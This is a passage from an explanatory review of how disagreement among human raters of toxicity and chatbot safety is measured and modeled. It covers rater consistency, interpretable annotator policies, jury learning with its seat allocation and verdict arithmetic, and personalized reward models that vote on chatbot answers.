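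This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict recorded labels. By the same calculation as for the Jigsaw data, if raters are equally inconsistent on all items, a model that always predicted each rater's usual answer would still match only about 85% of the recorded labels for offensive language. If raters instead always gave the same answer on about half the items and guessed on the rest, the limit would be 74%. The limit is probably higher for ordinary comments, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked items that had divided earlier raters. Still, the best system's 71% accuracy on the irony data looks less poor if those raters were similarly inconsistent.

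Inconsistency of this kind does less damage to a jury than a shared misreading, because independent errors partly cancel out.

Self-consistency doesn't work well as a filter. The 16 raters were all about equally inconsistent, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%, so there was no obvious group to remove. A rater who always clicks "safe" would score 100%. Experts can be inconsistent too. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert label the same three Sumerian myths several times, with weeks or months between attempts. Agreement between the expert's own labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect, even though the expert had written the labeling scheme. Three families of language models were much more consistent, at 0.50 to 0.85. A study of one expert labeling myths is weak evidence about safety ratings, but a developer who keeps only the most consistent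 raters may end up favoring people who had an AI do the work.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use repeat answers to learn why raters disagree. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. This theory is reasonable, but their test didn't support it. Two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed with each other, and their labels didn't explain the pattern of agreement.

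### Working out a rater's rules

Consistency scores don't show what a rater objects to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to use each rater's labels to recover the rules that rater follows. They call the results Annotator Policy Models.

They first turn each text into a list of concepts, such as "weaponry" or "drug acquisition". For one version, a language model listed the safety-related words and phrases in an existing dataset, and the researchers merged similar ones, leaving 483 concepts. Software then marked the concepts in each text, about ten on average. The concepts should describe only what is in the text, so that differences between two raters' models come from the raters.

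A simple model then links the concepts to one rater's labels. It takes one of two forms. In the regression,

$$P(\text{unsafe})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_c w_c z_c\Big),\qquad w_c\ge 0,$$

$z_c$ is 1 if concept $c$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_c$ is its weight for this rater, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The starting value $b$ is negative, so a text counts as safe unless the weights of the concepts present add up to enough to offset it. The alternative is a set of rules, any one of which makes a text unsafe. For the language model GPT-4o, the learned rules included "weaponry" alone, and "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

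Neither form allows a concept to make a text safer. This prevents silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food", but it makes mitigating circumstances awkward to represent. If a rater accepts a conversation about drugs because the chatbot refuses to help, the model can't subtract anything for the refusal, so it needs a concept for complying instead.

The method also does not fully separate facts from judgments. Its learned models use concepts such as "harm", "toxicity" and "offensive content". Whoever or whatever decides that a text contains offensive content has already made part of the judgment that the method attributes to the rater.

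### Checks on language-model raters

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as raters, using two safety datasets. The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but the 20 accuracy figures for these raters range from 71% to 83%, and only five exceed 80%. For one small model, the rules caught only 47% of the texts it had labeled unsafe.

In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when acting as "Alice" and drugs as safe when acting as "Bob". The concepts that appeared only in Alice's learned model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. So the method can recover a clear difference that corresponds directly to its concepts, but human raters rarely differ so neatly.

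The researchers also checked whether the raters really used the learned rules. GPT-4o made small edits to unsafe texts, removing the concepts that a rater's model had relied on, and the rater then judged the new version. In most cases the rater's answer matched the model's prediction. But some edits would have changed almost any rater's answer, whatever rule they had been following. In one, instructions for shipping a bomb became instructions for shipping a gift. In others, GPT-4o only added a note that the text was fictional.

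All these accuracy figures come from language-model raters. Oesterling and colleagues report none for the individual human raters in DICES, so it is unclear how well the rules describe any one of them.

### What the rules suggest about DICES raters

For DICES, the researchers added concepts that describe the user's and the chatbot's behavior, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted rules to each of the 123 raters, including the 19 flagged ones, and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Three differences stood out:

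- Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions, which can encourage a user to continue with a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues classify judging the user as a failure to follow the task, and the other two as signs of an unclear policy.

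They also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. The rules for millennials covered a conversation in which a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a reply about tea for a cough, which one could read as medical advice, but raters with a high school education or less did not.

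Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that the combined policy covers what any group finds harmful. But the rules can only make texts unsafe, so a group that considers the majority too strict, for instance about its own slang, gains nothing. Each group's rules also come from a majority vote within the group, so they still leave out the views of members who were outvoted.

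### Responsiveness to severity

Raters who use a scale differently may still agree on which items are worse. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) measured whether higher scores from a group correspond to more severe harm. They looked at how well a group separates severe cases from mild ones and how well it uses each step of the scale to mark an increase in severity.

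A group can recognize the worst images even if its lower scores don't track severity as the safety guidelines define it. For example, at each score from 1 to 3, 30% of the images might violate the guidelines, compared with 80% of the images the group scores 4.

Nobody can observe true severity, so Mishra and colleagues used two substitutes on the DIVE images, the labels of trained raters who followed guidelines and the scores of all the other crowd raters. Measured against the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups were the weakest at marking increases in severity, though they separated severe from mild cases about as well as others. Measured against the crowd, Black groups were the weakest at both. Which groups look unresponsive can therefore depend on whose judgment serves as the standard. On the toxicity data, with the crowd as the standard, raters who considered religion important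 scored lower, as did LGBTQ+ raters, who are among the people jury learning was meant to include.

Mishra and colleagues stress that nobody should use these measures to exclude groups, but they suggest selecting the most responsive raters from every group to improve the data. This is risky for a jury, because a developer who fills the Black seats with the Black raters closest to the crowd's judgment removes much of the disagreement those seats were supposed to represent, even though the jury still looks diverse.

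### When the error is itself in dispute

When raters disagree because some failed to follow the task, Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control. They recommend a clearer policy for ambiguity, and deliberation about how to include different views for conflicts of values. Jury learning includes a view by giving it a seat on the jury. Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and conflicts of values are hard to separate, and even their clearest example of a mistake is doubtful.

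That example is judging the user instead of the chatbot. The DICES interface highlighted the chatbot's last reply. In presentation slides, Aroyo and colleagues say the safety questions are about the bot's last utterance, but in their paper they describe them as asking whether the conversation contains harmful content. If the raters' instructions were similarly mixed, the wording was at fault. Some raters may also have understood the task and given the same labels because they believed a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with someone who is being racist.

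A developer could restate the instruction and ask such a rater to judge ten of the conversations again. If the rater changed answers only at the usual rate of about one in four, seven or more changes would occur less than 1% of the time. Seven or more changes would therefore suggest, though not prove, that the rater had misunderstood the instruction, since a paid rater may follow a correction they disagree with. A rater who keeps the same answers and can explain them probably holds a view.

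A clearer policy on deflection would take a side in the dispute. If it permits the chatbot to change the subject, the raters who objected are making errors, and if it requires the chatbot to correct the user, the experts' labels are wrong. Mishra and colleagues distinguish trained raters, who apply prescribed rules, from crowd raters, who report what they find harmful. A developer who wants to enforce a company policy can reasonably treat departures from it as errors, but one who wants to know what the public finds unsafe can't, because the departures are evidence of it.

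Giving a rater a seat on the jury preserves their disputed views, but it also preserves their errors. The same rater may have a considered objection to deflection and misunderstand the question about political content. DICES records a separate answer to each question, so a developer can drop only the rater's answers to the misunderstood one, which isn't possible with a single toxicity score.

The rater who called everything safe is also hard to classify. That person may have clicked without reading, or may sincerely think that no chatbot reply in the set could harm an adult. Spending ten seconds on each conversation would suggest the first explanation, while spending two minutes would suggest the second. A developer can flag the records of questionable raters instead of deleting them, compute the jury's verdicts with and without those raters, and have a person review the items on which the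 verdict changes.

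## Choosing the jury and computing its verdict

After settling which raters stay in the pool, the developer decides whose predicted judgments count and how much. In jury learning, the developer does this by allotting jury seats. Gordon and colleagues use twelve seats by default, the usual size of an American jury, but a jury can be any size that the pool can fill.

### Filling the seats

The developer attaches a "juror sheet" to each seat. A sheet can list one characteristic, such as being Black, or several, such as being a Black LGBTQ+ woman. The developer can also pick a particular rater for a seat. The program fills each remaining seat at random from the raters who fit its sheet.

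Setting how many jurors have each characteristic doesn't determine how many have both. *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of a parents' forum whose moderator wants six of the twelve jurors to be women and eight to be parents. A jury with anywhere from two to six mothers would meet those totals, so the verdict on a comment about childbirth could depend on how the moderator combines the two characteristics on the sheets.

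A sheet also doesn't control characteristics it doesn't list. If it lists only "woman", the program draws from the women in the pool, with whatever mix of ages and politics they have. Giving a man's seat to a woman may therefore also make the jury older or more liberal. Jury learning has no step to prevent this, but Chen and Lee (2026), who simulated teams of moderators with the same toxicity dataset in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reweighted the raters so that their other characteristics matched a reference population.

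The program never seats the same rater twice on a jury, so it blocks groups with too few raters to fill their seats. A group with exactly four raters for four seats passes, but the same four then sit on every jury, and drawing more juries doesn't show how other people like them might have judged. Chen and Lee instead let the same rater be drawn more than once, but limited how heavily any rater could count. When they tried to simulate teams that were more than 60% Hispanic, the actual Hispanic share stopped rising, partly because the dataset has few older Hispanic respondents.

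### A hundred juries and one verdict

The model first predicts how every rater in the pool would rate the new comment. The program then draws 100 juries that fit the sheets. It averages the twelve predicted ratings in each jury if the task calls for a score, or takes a majority vote if it calls for a category. It reports the result of the median jury.

It also reports the share of sampled juries that reached each verdict, which is different from the split of votes within one jury. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, 85% of the sampled juries reach the verdict "toxic", while eight of the twelve jurors (67%) vote "toxic" on the jury that the program displays.

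The procedure for scores comes from median-of-means, a statistical method for estimating an average from data that may contain extreme values. *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (Laforgue, Clémençon and Bertail, 2019) describes the original version, which splits the data into separate blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. It also analyzes a version that draws the blocks at random, so that they can overlap, which is close to what jury learning does. It proves that, with a suitable number and size of blocks, the result is very likely to be close to the true average. A jury's score can therefore be treated as an estimate of an average, and one can work out which average it estimates.

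### The verdict as a weighted average

Suppose group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ seats, and the model's predictions for comment $i$ average $\bar y_{ig}$ across the group's members in the pool. Each member is equally likely to get a seat, so each of the group's seats contributes $\bar y_{ig}$ on average. The expected score of a jury is then

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar y_{ig}.$$

This is a weighted average of the groups' mean scores, and the weights are the seat shares. If a group that averages 0.6 has eight seats and a group that averages 1.3 has four, the expected score is

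$$\frac{8(0.6)+4(1.3)}{12}\approx 0.83,$$

which is below the cutoff of 1, so the verdict is "not toxic". Gordon and colleagues use the same formula when they search for juries that would reverse a verdict.

The averages of individual juries scatter around this number. If the predicted ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the jury averages have a standard deviation of $0.8/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.23$. The median jury can differ from the weighted average if the jury averages are skewed, but averaging twelve ratings removes most of the skew. Even with strongly skewed ratings, the difference is only about 0.02 points. Drawing just 100 juries adds a random error of about 0.03 points.

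A developer who wants only the score could therefore skip the juries and compute the weighted average directly, since the model has already made a prediction for every rater. On a five-point scale, using the median jury protects little against bad predictions for a few jurors. Suppose the model's predictions are 3 points too high for 5% of the potential jurors. The weighted average rises by 0.15, and the median jury's score rises almost as much, by about 0.135, because 46% of the juries contain at least one of these raters.

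Survey researchers have long used the same kind of weighting. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies it before training. It compares each group's share of a target population with its share of the raters and copies the labels of underrepresented groups until the data match the population. If a group supplies 10% of the raters but should count for a third, each of its labels counts about 3.3 times. These weights are fixed when the model is trained, whereas a developer using jury learning can change the seats without retraining.

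### What separate jurors add

A weighted average doesn't reveal disagreement within the groups. If a group's mean score is 1, all its members may find the comment slightly toxic, or half may rate it 0 and the other half 2. Redrawing the jury gives nearly the same result each time if the members agree, but the results vary if they are split. In the example with eight and four seats, about 24% of the juries would score the comment 1 or higher and call it toxic, although the weighted average is 0.83.

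That percentage depends on the size of the jury. With 48 seats in the same proportions, it would fall from 24% to about 7%, even if nobody's judgment changed.

The interface shows each juror's background and past ratings. It also shows where the juror's predicted rating lies among those of the whole group, which Gordon and colleagues included so that developers wouldn't take one juror's view as typical of the group.

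### Majority votes inside each jury

If each juror casts a vote, the strength of their views no longer matters. Suppose seven jurors would rate a comment 0.5 and five would rate it 2. Their average is 1.125, so averaging the scores labels the comment toxic, but a vote clears it by seven to five. If eight jurors would rate a comment 1.1 and four would rate it 0, the average is only 0.73, so averaging clears the comment, but a vote labels it toxic by eight to four.

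A minority that objects strongly can therefore prevail when the jury averages scores but not when it votes. Under averaging, each seat that moves from the group averaging 0.6 to the group averaging 1.3 raises the expected result by 0.06 points, but moving a seat often doesn't change the outcome of a vote. If everyone in the first group votes "not toxic" and everyone in the second votes "toxic", the second group loses with five seats or fewer, ties with six and wins with seven or more.

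Real groups are rarely unanimous. Suppose 30% of the first group and 80% of the second would vote "toxic". If the first group has eight seats and the second has four, 47% of all votes are for "toxic" on average, but only 27% of juries have a majority for it. A majority votes "not toxic" in 48% of juries, and the other 25% are tied at six votes each. A developer who chooses an even number of seats therefore also needs a rule for ties. The median of many yes-or-no verdicts is the more common one, so people who would vote "toxic" can supply nearly half of the votes and still lose on every comment of this kind.

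### Seats that depend on the item

The jurors best placed to judge a comment may depend on its topic, so Gordon and colleagues allow conditional juries, whose composition changes from item to item. In their sample code, six seats stay the same, and the other six go to women if the post contains "#metoo" and to Black raters if it contains "#blm". In another example, a news-sharing site reserves four seats according to the section where a post appears.

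With scores, a conditional jury's verdict is still a weighted average, but the weights depend on the item. Simple rules are easy to inspect but also easy to get around, because someone who leaves out the hashtag gets a different jury for an otherwise identical insult. Gordon and colleagues suggest grouping comments by topic instead, but this relies on another model to choose the right topic.

In 2023, Fleisig and colleagues automated the choice of jury. They argued that a person picking a jury may not know whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors likely to confirm their own opinion. Their system uses one language model to name the groups a text might harm, finds the raters whose profiles match those groups, and uses a second model to predict their ratings. In effect, the jury consists entirely of members of the targeted group. The researchers intended the result mainly as a warning that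 this group may disagree with the majority, so that a person can review the text again.

To check the first model, they labeled the groups targeted in 100 comments by hand. The model identified exactly the right groups in 58% of the comments and at least some of them in 81%. For the other 19%, the system uses the judgments of the wrong people or of nobody. A third of the groups the model missed were racial.

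The full system predicted the average rating of the targeted group's members with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. Each comment has only five raters, so this average probably often comes from one or two people. On the comments that those members found at least slightly offensive, which are the ones the system is meant for, the error was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the simpler model. An error of 0.80 is large when the cutoff is 1.

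Some of the predicted targets, including "Syrian", "Russian", "non-violent" and "racist", also show why a rule that always seats the targeted group needs supervision. The raters' profiles don't record nationality, so the program can't find Syrian jurors, and few developers would want racists to decide whether insults against racists are acceptable.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, build on this work but do without individual jurors. Their model represents a comment $x$, the rater's group $a$ and the targeted group $t$ as

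$$z(x,a,t)=h(x)+W_a e_a+W_t e_t,$$

where $h(x)$ is the text's list of numbers, $e_a$ and $e_t$ are embeddings for the two groups, and $W_a$ and $W_t$ adjust those embeddings to the text's format. The model has one output head for each rater group and one for each targeted group, and it adds the outputs of the two relevant heads. With ten rater groups and twenty possible targets, it needs 30 heads, while a separate head for each pair would require 200. That also helps with sparse data, because some pairs account for only about 1% of the labels.

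The developer then sets a weight $\pi(a,t)$ for each rater group on each kind of target. For example, women might count for half of the result when a comment targets women and for less when it doesn't. These explicit weights do the same job as the allocation of seats in a conditional jury. This approach also protects raters' privacy better, since training requires only their group memberships. But the model makes the same prediction for every member of a group, so a developer can't use it to see which members would object or to seat a particular person.

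### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

When a jury clears a comment, the developer may want to know what kind of jury would have called it toxic. Gordon and colleagues call this a counterfactual jury. If group $g$ has $n_g$ seats now and would have $n_g^*$ in the new jury, their program minimizes

$$\sum_g (n_g-n_g^*)^2.$$

The number of seats must stay the same, every $n_g^*$ must be a nonnegative integer, and the new weighted average must be above the cutoff.

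In the example above, a group averaging 0.6 has eight seats, a group averaging 1.3 has four, and the score is 0.83. Each seat that moves to the second group adds $0.7/12\approx 0.058$ points, so two seats aren't enough. With three, the groups have five and seven seats, and the score is

$$\frac{5(0.6)+7(1.3)}{12}\approx 1.01.$$

The verdict changes to "toxic" by a narrow margin. With the same scatter as before, about 51% of the new juries would call the comment toxic. If the developer drew 100 juries and took the median, the verdict would still be "not toxic" in nearly four runs out of ten. Moving a fourth seat raises the score to 1.07, and the new verdict then holds in about 99% of runs. A developer who relies on counterfactual juries should therefore require a small margin above the cutoff.

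Because the formula squares the changes, the change it scores as smallest isn't always the one that moves the fewest seats. Moving three seats from one group to another gives $3^2+3^2=18$. Moving two seats between those groups and two between another pair gives $4\times 2^2=16$, so if both options reversed the verdict, the program would return the second, although it moves four seats.

Reallocating seats can't always reverse the verdict. If every group's mean score is below 1, every weighted average is too, so anyone who wants the comment removed has to dispute the predictions or the cutoff instead of the jury's composition. When a reversal is possible, the solution may give a small group more seats than it has raters, so the developer also has to limit each group's seats to the number of raters available.

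### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities to see how people would make these choices. Seventeen worked on Discord, five on Reddit and two on Twitch, with some working on more than one. In an online survey about a made-up platform called YourPlatform, they saw sample comments and allotted twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The method is meant to help people choose well by showing them the consequences of their choices, but the moderators didn't see these because the researchers computed the juries' verdicts afterwards.

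The analysis covers 16 of the 18 juries, because two moderators used the option "Other" to mean "anyone". The researchers compared these juries with the typical mix of raters who labeled a comment in the toxicity dataset, 74% of whom were White.

Non-White jurors had 2.9 times their share in the dataset, or about nine of the twelve seats. Non-binary jurors had 31.5 times their share. This multiple is large because few raters were non-binary. If about 1% were, as in the data Chen and Lee used, 31.5 times that share is just under four seats. The moderators seem to have divided the seats roughly equally between women, men and non-binary people.

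That fits the reasons they gave. Thirteen of the 16 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they had favored the groups that the sample comments targeted. Those samples were chosen to cover a range of toxicity and disagreement, so the moderators had probably just read some hateful comments. Four of the 18 participants were non-binary themselves, and all 18 were under 35. Another group of moderators might well have allotted the seats differently.

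Equal shares are also hard to fill when some groups in the pool are very small. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the juror sheets because the moderators had asked for more people with some combination of characteristics than the dataset contained. Chen and Lee left non-binary respondents out of their simulations because there were too few of them. In the moderators' juries, this group had about a third of the weight.

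### How much of the change came from the jury

The moderators' juries disagreed with a standard classifier on an average of 13.6% of comments, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. *Jury Learning* presents this as evidence that the choice of jury matters, and Mitchell Gordon, the paper's first author, calls it "a lot of different decisions" in the Stanford HAI article.

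But the comparison changed both the model and the mix of raters. The standard classifier was trained on merged labels, while the juries' verdicts came from the rater-level model, so some decisions would probably have differed even if the moderators had chosen the dataset's own mix of raters. Running the rater-level model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the dataset's mix, would isolate the effect of composition. The paper's main text doesn't include this test.

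Changing the model could have a large effect. According to Chen and Lee, the average rating in this dataset is 0.99, almost exactly at the cutoff, so a small difference in scores can put many comments on the other side. Suppose comments' scores follow a bell curve centered on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a second model's scores differ from the first's by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two models would then disagree on about 13% of comments, even if they were meant to represent the same people's views. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that 13.6% could arise even if the jury's composition had no effect.

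Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. This doesn't settle whether jury composition caused the changes either, because comments with scores near the cutoff tend to divide raters, and any two models would disagree about those most often. The variation between moderators is better evidence for an effect of composition, since the model and the baseline were the same for all of them, though the random draws may account for some of the variation.

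### Changing only the composition

Chen and Lee tested the composition more directly, using raters' recorded decisions. The raters had rated each comment's toxicity and said whether it should be removed. In each of 2,000 runs per composition, the researchers drew a team of 20. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it, and that person's answer decided whether the comment stayed. They then calculated how much the average toxicity of the remaining comments had fallen according to each group's ratings.

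As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity perceived by women fell from 22.5% to 12%. No model changed, so this substantial difference came from the team's composition alone. Those compositions are extreme, but a team with the gender balance of the general population reduced the toxicity perceived by women by 17.5%, and one resembling Reddit's mostly male moderators reduced it by 12.1%.

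Allocating seats in proportion to the population didn't protect all groups equally. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users benefited less than others until LGB moderators made up about 40% of the team. Black users benefited least in almost every composition except those with mostly Black moderators. Chen and Lee conclude that moderators from other groups leave up too much of what Black users find toxic. Their regressions also show that as Black and LGB respondents find a comment more toxic, their demand for its removal rises less steeply than other respondents' does. These groups may therefore benefit less partly because they are more reluctant to remove comments they dislike.

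The study also compared decision rules. Most raters hadn't seen most comments, so the researchers filled in the missing decisions with a model similar to the one used in jury learning. The table shows gaps in percentage points, and a positive gap means moderation reduced perceived toxicity more for LGB users than for everyone else.

| Rule for removing a comment | Gap with 10% LGB moderators | Gap with 90% LGB moderators |
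|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | −5.9 | +4.8 |
| Majority of five | −5.9 | +2.9 |
| Majority of twenty | −5.1 | +1.4 |
| Any one of five can remove | −13.8 | +18.6 |

Jury composition matters most when a single objection is enough to remove a comment, partly because aggregation rules differ greatly in how many comments they remove. Raters wanted to remove a comment only about 15% of the time. If five reviewers each had a 15% chance of objecting, independently of one another, at least one would object to 56% of comments, but a majority would object to fewer than 3%. Real reviewers agree more often than this assumes, so the true difference is smaller. A developer who debates who sits on the jury but keeps the default aggregation rule may be neglecting the more important choice.

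The model that filled in the missing decisions was fairly good at predicting individual decisions, with an ROC AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a model that used only the text. But on the most toxic comments, it predicted differences between groups only about half as large as the real ones. Chen and Lee tried six other designs, and none solved the problem. They then adjusted the predictions for each group to match its observed behavior, which restored 69% to 81% of the real differences. Without such an adjustment, a jury model may change its verdicts too little when the jury's composition changes, and the developer could wrongly conclude that composition hardly matters.

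Xu and colleagues rebuilt jury learning's predictive model as a baseline for DEM-MoE, their mixture-of-experts model. DEM-MoE did about as well as the baseline on politeness and toxicity, was significantly more accurate on safety ratings, and trained roughly twice as fast. They judged each item by averaging the predictions for its raters, without allotting jury seats. These later studies all use stored ratings, and none describes a live platform where modeled juries decide which comments stay up.

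## Using a jury of reward models to choose an AI system's answer

Jury learning gives one item a label or a score. A chatbot can write many answers to the same question, and a developer may want a jury to pick one. Each juror then has to compare answers, and the jury needs a rule for combining the jurors' rankings into a single choice.

Developers usually train a chatbot with a single reward model, which scores how good a response is and is fitted to the pooled choices of all raters. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of the problem this creates when people disagree. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the developer can always give that answer and disappoint the other 49% every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support and disappoint everybody about half the time. They propose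 using a personalized reward model instead, which scores responses as one particular person would.

Such models were originally meant to give each user a different answer, but a jury uses them to choose one answer for everybody. Some people still won't get the answer they prefer, but the developer can decide whose preferences count and look up who those people are.

### A short list of weights for each person

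Raters mostly pick the better of two responses instead of scoring them. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores. If $R_j(x,y)$ is person $j$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that this person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P_j(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(R_j(x,y)-R_j(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

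Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more comparisons than anybody wants to make. Low-rank reward modeling assumes instead that people's tastes are different mixtures of a few ingredients. It learns $K$ scoring functions that everyone shares, and each person gets a list of $K$ weights:

$$R_j(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Suppose the first function measures formality and the second brevity. One answer scores (2, 0) and another scores (0, 1). A person with the weights (0.8, 0.2) values them at 1.6 and 0.2, and prefers the formal answer with probability 80%. A person with the weights (0.1, 0.9) values them at 0.2 and 0.9, and prefers it with probability 33%. (Learned functions don't come with names like these.)

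Three research groups published nearly the same design in early 2025. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, fit the shared functions and all the weights together by minimizing

$$\sum_j\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{(x,y,y')\in D_j}-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{jk}\big[\phi_k(x,y)-\phi_k(x,y')\big]\Big),$$

where $D_j$ holds person $j$'s comparisons, with the preferred response written first. Dividing by $|D_j|$ gives every person the same influence on the shared functions, however many comparisons they made. To add a new person, the developer freezes the functions and fits only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression.

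Unlike LoRe, the other two designs allow negative weights, so they can represent a person who dislikes what others like without a separate function for that dislike.

The shared functions have to be learned from data that show which rater made each choice. Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights on top of a reward model trained on pooled choices, and this did no better than not personalizing. The pooled model had apparently not learned the features on which people differ.

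They also prove a bound on how far performance on the training data can differ from performance on new people. With $m$ raters who make $n$ comparisons each, its main term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\Big(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\Big)},$$

where the two variances describe how much the model's error varies within a rater and between raters. If both equal 1, then 1,000 comparisons from 10 raters give 0.32, and 1,000 from 100 raters give 0.10. More comparisons from the same few raters can't remove the second part. The bound is lowest with one comparison per rater, but that would be a poor plan for a jury, because one comparison says almost nothing about a juror's own weights.

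### Are ten comparisons enough?

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) claim in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that about ten comparisons are enough to learn a new person's preferences. For each comparison, their system picks the pair of responses for which the person's preference is most uncertain, given the earlier answers. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

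The evidence for ten comparisons comes mostly from users simulated by language models. In one test, each simulated user had two traits, such as a liking for short answers, drawn from seven opposing pairs. Personalized responses beat the original ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. But real people are harder to learn than these simulated users, because the traits allow only 84 different users. In principle, seven perfectly chosen comparisons with error-free answers could tell all 84 apart.

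Shenfeld and colleagues also tested 28 volunteers, using 15 comparisons to fit each person's weights and another 15 to test those weights. The volunteers preferred the personalized answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The researchers did not compare the personalized answers with answers tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain may come from changes most people would have liked.

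Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on existing choices by real people. In the PRISM dataset, 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. LoRe predicted 71.0% of further choices correctly for 643 people who weren't in the training data, using fewer than four comparisons from each on average. One shared reward model got 61.0%, and guessing would get 50%. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each of 20 new raters, LoRe scored 66.2% and the shared model scored 60.0%. When the training data included more comparisons from each rater, the scores were closer, at 66.7% and 64.3%.

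A ten-point gain from fewer than four comparisons is surprisingly large. Some of it may come from better shared functions rather than the personal weights. Giving all the new people the same average weights would separate the two effects, but the main results don't include that test.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that these methods give each person a single list of weights and treat it as equally certain for everyone, whether someone always picks the same style or a different one each time. Their model gives each person a bell curve of possible preferences, which narrows as comparisons accumulate. It predicted choices better than the earlier methods on three datasets, including PRISM. A jury could draw an uncertain juror's weights afresh from this curve for each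 vote, so a verdict that depended on guesswork would tend to change from vote to vote.

Predicting personal preferences is still difficult for larger models too. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76% accuracy in any subject area.

### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, combines low-rank reward models with voting. The concern behind it is that an AI system trained on today's values may go on applying them after society has changed. The method has three stages:

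1. The developer learns the shared scoring functions, and a list of weights for each rater, from a large set of comparisons.
2. When a question arrives, the language model writes several candidate answers. Each juror's reward model ranks them, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the system returns the winner.
3. Later, the developer puts a small selection of the original comparisons to new people, fits their weights with the functions frozen, and adds them to the rater pool.

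The jurors vote with rankings because their scores have no common unit. Doubling all of a juror's weights leaves the ranking unchanged but doubles that juror's influence on an average. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger weights, so averaging would give them more influence for a reason unrelated to whose views should count. Averaging would also make separate jurors unnecessary. Each juror's score is a weighted sum of the same functions, so the jury's average score equals the score of one imaginary juror with the average weights.

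Freedman's experiment used only simulated raters. They represented people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, each with weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the weights by hand and divided each century's people into two camps. For example, three quarters of the 16th-century people were traditionalists, who valued authority and purity and disliked equality, and the rest were reformists. The six concerns also served as the shared functions, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn such functions.

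Claude Opus 5 wrote ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Two fresh instances of the same model rated how strongly each answer upheld or opposed each concern. Every simulated person made 20 comparisons on other questions, and the program used these to estimate how much weight that person gave each concern. The estimated weights put 86% to 91% of pairs of answers in the same order as the true weights. This figure is optimistic because the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the program fitted.

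Each jury had 30 members, all from one century or ten from each, and the program drew 200 juries of each kind. (Jury learning also redraws its juries, but it reports the median as the verdict. Here the repetition measures how stable the winner is.) Freedman compared four voting rules:

- Under plurality, the answer with the most first places wins.
- Under the Borda count, an answer gets a point from each juror for every answer ranked below it.
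- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and passes those jurors' votes to their next choice.
- Copeland's method compares the answers two at a time and elects the one that wins the most majority contests.

Three questions and three centuries gave nine single-century cases. In seven of them, the answer elected most often was the same under all four rules. With the mixed juries, this was true for one of the three questions.

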